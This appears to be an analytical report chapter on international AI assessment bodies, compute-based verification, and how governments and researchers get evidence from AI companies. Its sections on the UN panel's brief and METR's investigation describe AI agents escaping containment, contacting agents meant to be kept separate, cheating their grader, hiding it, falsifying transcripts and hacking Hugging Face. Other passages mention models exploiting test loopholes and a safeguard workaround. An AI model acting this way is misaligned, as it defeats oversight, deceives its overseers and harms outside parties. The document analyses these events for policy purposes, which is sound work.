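People who call for an IAEA for AI usually have inspections in mind. The comparison is weakest on accounting for material, because a model's weights can be copied. A yearly inventory could show that 8 kg of plutonium was missing from a store, but it would not show that someone had copied a model and was running it in another country, because the original would still be on the server.

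AI models are also harder to measure than plutonium. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, notes that small changes in how a tester words a question can greatly alter a model's results. It also cites Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is very different from helping an amateur make a weapon. Even a failed test is reassuring only if the testers drew out everything the model could do.

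Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks a comprehensive ban on AI would be almost impossible to verify. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he points to the secrecy of advanced work, the huge number of users and how easily AI spreads into other products. He is probably right about a ban on all AI, but most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

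The analogy with nuclear inspection is strongest for computing power. Advanced chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, and large numbers of them need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. Analysts can estimate how many operations a training run used from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The European Union's AI Act already applies extra rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The proposed treaties would set limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. This ten-thousand-fold range suggests there is little agreement on how much computing should be treated as the equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium.

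Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing needed for a given AI result falls quickly as algorithms improve, so any limit on computing would soon be out of date. If the computing needed falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about a ninth of that in two years. Some researchers therefore suggest revising the limit every couple of months.

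Inspectors of AI chips would also face the plutonium plant's accounting problem. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in normal use. If inspectors lose track of 1% of them for a year, those 1,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the European threshold. Counting chips should be easier than weighing plutonium in a solution, but inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, and they couldn't sample dust for evidence of a finished calculation.

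These difficulties are much more serious for an inspector than for an analyst. An inspector enforcing a limit has to find the missing 1%, because it may be the part somebody is hiding. An analyst who wants to know how fast a country's computing power is growing can accept an error of 1%, or even 10%. She would still need other evidence to say what the resulting models can do, and the companies that built the newest models hold most of the evidence about them.

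## The international bodies that already assess AI

Three international efforts assess AI, but no international body can make an AI company hand over its records. Britain hosts the International AI Safety Report, which has advisers from around the world. The General Assembly created the UN Panel. Both review other people's findings. The third effort, a network through which national AI institutes compare their methods, is the only one that runs tests.

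### A report with a British host

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. They backed a plan for a scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, to chair it. An interim version came out six months later and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026.

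Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to companies, civil society groups, a group of senior researchers, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers accept the comments they find appropriate, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the result. Unlike at the IPCC, a government cannot delay publication because it dislikes a sentence.

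Britain has more control over the report's administration than over its text. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The British Crown owns the copyright but has released the report under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. If a British government lost interest, another country could take over the text, though it would have to find the staff and the money.

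The writers are less international than the advisers. About two thirds of the 33 listed under Bengio work for American or British organisations. Concordia AI, in Beijing, is the only employer on the list outside Europe and North America. Like the environmental assessments that Biermann studied, the report has few writers based in developing countries, though many of its advisers come from them.

It is less clear whether the United States backed the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues report that over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and they name three organisations and 29 countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia. The United States is not among them, though it nominated an adviser for the first edition. The list may be incomplete, because the word "including" introduces it, but its 32 names are enough to account for "over 30", so the US government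 most likely did not nominate anyone. American scientists still helped write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it.

This counts against premise 2, that countries discount evidence from another country's institution. China nominated an adviser despite the British host, while the United States, one of Britain's closest allies, seems to have stayed away. Nominating an adviser takes little effort, so it doesn't prove that Chinese officials trust the findings. But if the British base were a serious problem, you would expect China to be more likely than the United States to stay away.

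### What the Safety Report found

Bengio and colleagues found that AI had kept improving, especially in mathematics, coding and working without supervision. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Progress was uneven, and the same systems could still fail to count objects in a picture. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten used AI.

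Another finding was that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before releasing a model. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, but most such measures were still voluntary.

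Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. They took more specific scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that surveys experts and people with good forecasting records. They do not recommend any policies.

A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. Bengio's team finished writing the first edition on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had far outperformed earlier ones on hard tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about it. In October and November 2025 his team published two short updates, one mainly on capabilities and one on safeguards, rather than wait for the second edition.

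Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment from the second edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, and partly to complement the UN Panel, much as Pouget and colleagues had proposed in 2024. The narrower scope allows more detail, but some of the dropped subjects matter most to countries that use AI without building it. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential.

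### How the UN Panel works

In September 2024 a group of UN advisers called for a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The General Assembly created one through resolution 79/325 in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The panel published its first report on 1 July, almost two years after the proposal. Bengio's team had published its interim report only six months after Bletchley, because one willing government could supply a secretariat straight away.

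The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, but it voted against the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against. The other 74 UN members abstained or did not vote. Guterres said the panel would let all countries discuss AI "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

The 40 members come from 37 countries. No country may have more than two, and only the United States, China and Germany have that many. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They must also disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest to the UN. Tucker and colleagues complained that members don't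 have to disclose these conflicts to the public.

Four members of the UN Panel have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The ozone panels accept industry experts' conflicts of interest in return for their inside knowledge. But an AI company's employee who sits on the UN Panel in a personal capacity presumably can't tell it about her employer's unpublished tests, so the panel may get the conflict of interest without the inside knowledge.

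The panel differs from the IPCC in three main ways. It reports every year and can publish shorter briefs in between. It started with few fixed rules, so its members had to work out their methods while writing. Most importantly, governments do not approve its text. Tucker and colleagues had been unsure whether states would filter the reports. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for its September brief, the panel states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. A UN office led by Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Gill coordinates the secretariat. The editors come from the United Nations University and answer to the panel on content.

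This freedom has already made a difference. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) stated that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and warned that such concentration could "enable authoritarian capture". Chinese, Russian and Iranian scientists are among the report's named members. At the IPCC's 2014 meeting in Berlin, delegates removed comparisons between groups of countries that were no more pointed than this. The panel's report is the best evidence so far for premise 3, which requires an outside body to win trust without subjecting its findings to political bargaining, but it is evidence only about the bargaining, not about trust.

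Forty members from 37 countries can still bargain among themselves. A passage on open-source AI mentions models from Europe, the United Arab Emirates and Russia, and projects in India, Japan and South Korea. These examples may have been included to inform readers or to keep anyone from feeling left out.

In the resolution, states also confined the panel to non-military AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons. The panel interprets this limit as excluding the military side of chemical and biological risks too. The panel is therefore poorly suited to studying how far military demand is driving AI development, which an analyst of AI's course would want to know.

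The American vote has not stopped the panel from working. Two Americans sit on it, and it had no US government funding to lose. The IPCC, by contrast, came to depend on US government money over decades. A new body may therefore survive American hostility more easily than an old one survives an American withdrawal. The panel would find it much harder to do without American evidence than without American money.

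### The preliminary report

The panel wrote its first report in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Its web page, *Preliminary Report*, lists seven subjects, from AI science to children's safety. The panel published the full text in English and French, and the summary in all six official UN languages.

In its section on AI science, the panel concludes that improvement has not slowed and may be accelerating. It relies largely on two charts adapted from Epoch AI, an American research group. One shows Epoch's index of about 40 tests, on which the best score rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. The other shows METR's time horizons, which doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that. The panel's summary gives a doubling time of four to seven months. Over a year, the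 time horizon would grow eightfold at the faster rate and a little over threefold at the slower one.

The panel then describes where AI may be heading:

- In the short term, it expects larger models, wide use of models that reason step by step, and early agents doing real work.
- In the medium term, it expects systems that can reason about cause and effect, networks of cooperating agents, and AI combined with robots.
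- In the long term, it lists agents that organise and improve themselves, and "exponential acceleration of the technology".

The UN Panel's medium-term outlook is the weakest part of its report. It gives no probabilities and no dates, so "medium term" could mean 2028 or 2040, and nobody could ever show that the outlook was wrong. It mentions shortages of energy and good data but doesn't estimate how much they might slow AI down. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues spend 12 pages on what AI may be able to do by 2030, and the OECD at least describes a future in which progress stalls.

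The panel handles uncertainty much better in its section on economics, which shows ministers how much economists disagree and some of the reasons why. It cites one estimate that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years and others that it will raise GDP by 5–7% over the same period. It also includes a scenario of full automation in which output grows roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. In a large survey of experts that the panel cites, most of the disagreement was about AI's effect on the economy rather than how fast AI would advance. The panel also reports American evidence that young workers in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse, and Danish evidence of almost no effect.

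The General Assembly wanted the panel to document disagreement as well as consensus. The panel says in a disclaimer that the report represents a broad consensus and that members need not endorse every point, but it does not identify where they differed. UNSCEAR documented disagreement better in 1958, when it published estimates for both sides of its dispute about leukaemia.

The haste led to some mistakes. One study found that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs of a kind that did not exist in 1940. The summary gives this as "over 60% of jobs", changes the year to 1945 and omits the United States. The panel also says that monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser surged 1,000%, from 20–30 to 423, when the increase was more than 1,300%. Neither mistake affects a conclusion, but the first presents an American finding as a global one, which the panel itself warns against when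 it complains that most economic evidence comes from rich countries. A review as thorough as the IPCC's might have caught both. The UN Panel planned to consult outside experts more widely after publication.

The panel's other sources include the International AI Safety Report, which it cites repeatedly, and documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bengio leads both the panel and the Safety Report, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the Safety Report. Agreement between the two reports should therefore not count as two independent confirmations. In a United Nations press release, Gill described the realities in the preliminary report as "independently verified". That is too strong, because the panel's job was to review existing research, and it had no means of checking what companies had measured. The panel itself was more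 careful, writing that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

### The brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about a security breach. According to the panel's page on the brief, AI agents carried out the breach between May and July without a human directing the individual steps. During OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests, the agents got around limits on their internet access and communicated with agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated the system that graded them and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

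Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length the brief's central argument, which distinguishes two kinds of AI failure. An AI may fail because it lacks knowledge or makes a mistake, and making it more capable usually helps. It may also competently pursue a goal that conflicts with what its users want. Researchers call this misalignment, and making the AI more capable can worsen it. The panel considers the OpenAI incident a documented example of misalignment.

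The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said researchers had long warned that this could happen when a system has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that permit it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel thinks that stopping this incident does not prove people could stop more capable agents.

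In its press release, the panel offers two explanations without choosing between them. The "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious possibility is that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security might be enough if only the first explanation is true, but both could easily be true at once. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra favours the more serious explanation and calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing the places where companies test AI.

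The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research, rather than investigating the incident itself. Hugging Face could partly check OpenAI's account against its own records of the attack, but it could not see what had happened inside OpenAI. METR could see some of that, because OpenAI had engaged it and another American group, Redwood Research, to assess how the models behaved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review was to be brief and confined to specific questions, and that METR had made clear it was not a full search for root causes.

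The most serious claim in the brief depends heavily on this evidence. According to Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), the panel called the agents' conduct malicious because they wrote in their reasoning that their actions were unauthorised, and the record of their behaviour shows that they took those actions anyway and tried to conceal them. Most of this material came from OpenAI. The panel's conclusion also assumes that the agents' written reasoning reflects how they decided what to do, and the panel itself had warned in July that a model's written reasoning is useful only if it is faithful. An official in Delhi who trusts the UN more than METR would therefore still be relying mostly on METR and OpenAI for this subject.

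There is no sign that this dependence made the panel lenient towards the company. The panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a strong conclusion to draw mainly from one incident, though Bengio says that other cases of misaligned goals exist. OpenAI was almost as blunt, calling the incident a "warning shot". It added that many other models would soon have comparable capabilities, which is probably true but also makes the problem seem less specific to OpenAI.

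The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. This omission is more defensible here than in the section on AI trajectories, because one incident can show that something is possible but not how often to expect it. To estimate a rate, the panel would have needed to know how many similar runs OpenAI had done without trouble. The panel separates what happened in 2026 from what might happen later. It also says the lack of a forecast is no reason to assume AI systems will stay controllable. It announced the findings as those of the whole panel and mentioned no dissent.

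It also made no recommendations. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with failures, for example through incident reporting, and argued that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. An international panel has an obvious interest in making that argument, but the breach of Australia's Medicare portal suggests the argument is right, because Australia learned of the breach only from OpenAI.

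The brief came out ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, took 12 days, but its AI-written summary described the attacker as a single agent. The brief reported about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The OECD's entry was a useful alert, but a government that wanted to understand what had gone wrong was better off waiting for METR and the panel. The panel released the brief unedited and promised to post later versions and keep the earlier ones listed, so readers will be able to see what it has corrected.

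### The network of national institutes

In November 2024, officials from nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor India was a founding member.

In 2025 the network and two of its members dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Trump administration gave it the job of promoting American competitiveness as well as testing models. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as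 its coordinator. The new name describes work the members can do together even when their governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

They have tested models jointly three times. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out shared tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. They measured its general knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts when answering questions about a text.

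The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. They compared human judgements of the answers with an AI's. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, though this varied with the language and the type of harm, and people still had to check the AI's judgements. A single national institute would have struggled to do this well, because the work needed speakers of each language who could tell whether an answer was harmful.

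The third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. All the founding members except the United States took part. They wanted to learn how to test agents consistently, not to rank the models.

This is the only original measurement by any of the three international efforts, and it required no treaty or new headquarters. But for the first two exercises, the institutes chose models whose weights anyone could download, so they needed no company's permission. The results help the institutes compare their methods but show little about what the most advanced models can do.

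The UN Panel described the network and similar forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggested a permanent UN platform for discussions between developers, governments and scientists. The criticism is fair if the network is meant to represent the world, but being small and informal may help its ten governments learn how to test models.

### Speed, breadth, depth and use

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | Network of institutes |
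|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Interim report six months after Bletchley, then roughly yearly, with two updates in between | First report about five months after the members' appointment, then yearly, with briefs in between | Three joint exercises, the first in November 2024 |
| Breadth | Risks from the most capable models | Seven subjects, but nothing military | Methods of testing |
| Depth | About 150 pages before the references | About 45 pages before the references | Its own tests, mainly of methods |
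| Who takes part | Advisers from 29 named countries and three organisations | 40 members from 37 countries | Nine countries and the EU at its launch |

The Safety Report is more useful for understanding where AI is heading, and the UN Panel's report for understanding what AI means for farming, schools or languages other than English. Neither is fast enough to follow individual models. The reported number of weekly users rose from 700 million in the Safety Report in February to "over a billion" in the panel's report in July, though neither figure is precise because companies do not publish comparable data.

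There is less evidence that governments use this work than that they welcome it. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 Safety Report. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a public discussion of the report that February with Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, and Adam Beaumont, who directs the UK AI Security Institute. Singapore had already used the report's first edition, though to help decide what to study rather than what to regulate. In April 2025 it brought together scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research, and they built on that edition.

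The UN Panel had an audience of governments from the start. Guterres and the co-chairs presented the preliminary report on 1 July, according to a United Nations transcript, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel intended its report to give the dialogue a common scientific starting point. Delegations had five days to read it and consult their capitals, so most probably arrived with their positions already settled. The next dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should show more clearly whether governments use the panel's findings in their arguments or only acknowledge them.

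When the report came out, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). On 21 September, the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control and indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed. The brief is very unlikely to have influenced the declaration unless diplomats saw it in advance, because they usually agree on such a text before leaders meet.

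## National AI institutes and access to company evidence

Premise 4 assumes that an institution outside any single country can get the evidence it needs. A few companies hold much of the best evidence about AI, and even a government-backed institute usually has to ask them for it. The UN Panel, for example, could explain the attack on Hugging Face largely because OpenAI had let outsiders read some of its records.

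### What the companies know

Anyone can pay to use most released models, download the weights of some others, and read companies' published reports on their models' abilities and risks, but the companies themselves know much more.

| Subject | What outsiders can see | What the company also has |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Announcements and leaks | The models themselves, sometimes for months before release |
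| Test results | The scores it publishes | Unpublished tests, and tests of versions without safeguards |
| Computing used in training | Estimates | Exact totals |
| Incidents | Accounts by the company and its victims | Logs of what each AI agent did and wrote |
| AI's part in the company's own research | Its public statements, and the occasional outside study | Records of which work AI did and how long it took |

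A missing figure can make a big difference when estimating the computing used to train a model. Training a standard language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta published both figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Meta's own total.

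OpenAI stopped publishing the training compute of its leading models with the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Suppose an outsider estimates that a closed model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The true figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the outsider couldn't tell whether it covers this one.

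### Access by agreement

Most of the access that companies give outsiders is voluntary. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that both companies agreed in August 2024 to let the American institute test their main models before and after release. The agreements were not legally binding. The British institute had already tested one of Anthropic's models before its release in June 2024.

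Testers who get access to a model before release can find problems while the company still has time to fix them. In the weeks before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the British institute, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get round its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part, so an analyst who sees only the companies that give her access may get too favourable a picture of the industry.

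METR's work on the Hugging Face attack is a good example of what voluntary access can achieve. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR, to its offices for two days at the end of July. They asked how OpenAI had compiled the data and pointed out gaps. They returned twice in August, bringing their total time there to six days. OpenAI gave them the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

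The transcripts gave METR evidence of why the agents had attacked. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. To pass a task, an agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They didn't need to steal the answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

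Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own records. The motive matters for prevention, because a company that thought the agents wanted answers might have concentrated on hiding the answers better. Even the transcripts were not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated.

OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover, and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. It could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. But METR could say at the top of the report if any important removals went unmentioned, and it said that none did.

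The size of the task also limited the investigation. OpenAI's data missed a small part of the agents' activity, and the transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which is over 3% of what Wallsten's institution would spend in a year.

METR's staff also acknowledged that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that knowing this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but this pressure is close to what Wallsten feared from institutions that rely on corporate goodwill.

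The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to go further and ask whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would work. This could take weeks or months. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, METR's report as posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms. The reader wanted companies to give investigators as much access as the US National Transportation Safety Board gets, by law if necessary.

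### Access by law

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can demand records by subpoena, but it cannot make safety rules or fine an airline. So a body can have a legal right to evidence without being a regulator. Laws that now apply to AI companies mostly give that right to regulators and other officials.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025). Developers with revenue of more than $500 million a year must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, including models the public may never have heard of. The penalty for a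 violation can reach $1 million, which is little to a company of this size.

The law exempts these reports from California's public records rules, so an outside analyst will have to rely on anonymized yearly summaries. The law also does not require an independent audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The federal government has moved more slowly. In October 2026 a new White House task force told developers that they had a duty to report security incidents. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the task force specified no penalties for failing to do so. It had just learned that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, was still working out how companies should report incidents, according to MeriTalk's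 *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His recommendations are due by 1 February 2027.

The European Union has broader powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information from developers. If these don't show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. A developer that refuses could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

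The European Commission serves 27 countries and can compel AI companies to produce evidence, so an institution outside any single country can have this power. But the Commission has it because those countries created a common legal system, and they are unlikely to do the same for a research institute.

The Commission's power to demand information is also narrower than an analyst would want. The Commission can use it to check that a developer is complying with the AI Act, but perhaps not to ask how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. It must keep trade secrets confidential. The rules mainly apply to models that companies offer in the EU, so they probably don't cover a model used only inside an office in San Francisco.

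### Access by purchase

An analyst who only needs released models can buy access like any other customer, though the company's terms of use may rule out some tests. She can publish what she likes because she doesn't need to please the company. If the company has released the weights, she can keep a copy and repeat her tests years later.

However, the model a researcher buys access to may differ from the one the company has. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. When a customer asked Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passed the request to another model, Opus 4.8, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. A researcher who tried to measure Fable 5's hacking ability as a customer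 could have measured Opus 4.8 instead.

### Eighteen days in June

Customers can also lose access within a day. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for all customers that day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

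Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique being used to find a few minor, already known software weaknesses, and replied that other public models could find them too. The government had given it only verbal evidence.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had promised to deal with security risks and work with the government on standards for future models. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 returned only for a vetted group of American organisations.

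The law firm article *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Mondaq, 2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Under those controls, letting a foreigner use restricted technology can count as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States.

By Anthropic's account, the order restricted access by nationality. If an institute had 20 researchers and 12 were not American, those 12 would have had to stop using the models whether the institute was in Geneva or Berkeley. In practice, the other eight would have lost access too, because Anthropic shut everyone out.

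An international institution could keep using any records and model weights it already had, and its immunities might stop anyone from seizing them. But immunity does not oblige a company to supply anything new. To keep receiving new evidence, the institution would need the United States to promise access even when American officials saw a threat to national security. Austria gave up the right to override its agreement with the IAEA on national security grounds, but this did not require it to give up control of its most valuable technology.

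An 18-day interruption would hardly affect an annual report, but it could ruin a two-week test before a model's release. Access to Anthropic's other models continued, so the interruption would not have affected research on those.

### Britain waits its turn

Britain's institute seemed much better placed than an international newcomer. It belongs to a close American ally, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government body of its kind. But Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

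Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official explanation was that the United States wanted time to secure its own systems first. That is a sensible reason to want the first look at a model that is good at hacking. But the news was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week arguing that his institute should play a leading role in AI safety.

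The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request (Rozen, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

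The American government has better access to American companies, but every other government's institute is foreign to them, so it is misleading to say that national institutes have better access than international ones. An international institution would probably be in a position like Britain's, but without a prime minister to ask companies for access on its behalf.

Being American would not guarantee an institution access either. Ten days before the June directive, the White House issued an executive order asking developers to give the US government an exclusive first look at certain models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, participation is voluntary and a classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

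### What governments want from their institutes

A government that pays for an institute can change its purpose. When Britain renamed its institute in 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change. He wanted it to focus on protecting Britain and its allies from people who would use AI against them. The government added that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and not on freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse.

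The American change went further. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reports that Lutnick said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, which would no longer hold innovators back. The new centre would examine foreign AI systems and international competition.

Both governments had defensible reasons. Britain's emphasis on security looks wise after the hacking incidents of 2026, and voters who elect a new government can expect it to change what public bodies do. But such changes are a problem for anyone tracking AI over ten years, because an institute that changes its questions after an election may stop collecting the figures they need.

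An institute with a duty to promote its country's industry also has a harder time persuading foreigners. In September 2025 the American centre reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than leading American ones. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Lutnick announced the report as proof that American AI "dominates". The tests may have been sound, and sceptics in Beijing could run similar ones because DeepSeek had released its weights. They couldn't have done so if the model had been secret.

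A larger budget does not guarantee earlier access to models. The British institute had to wait for Mythos 5.1 and the American one did not, though the British institute is the richer of the two. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, puts the British budget at about £66 million a year, more than seven times what Wallsten wants for his institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024.

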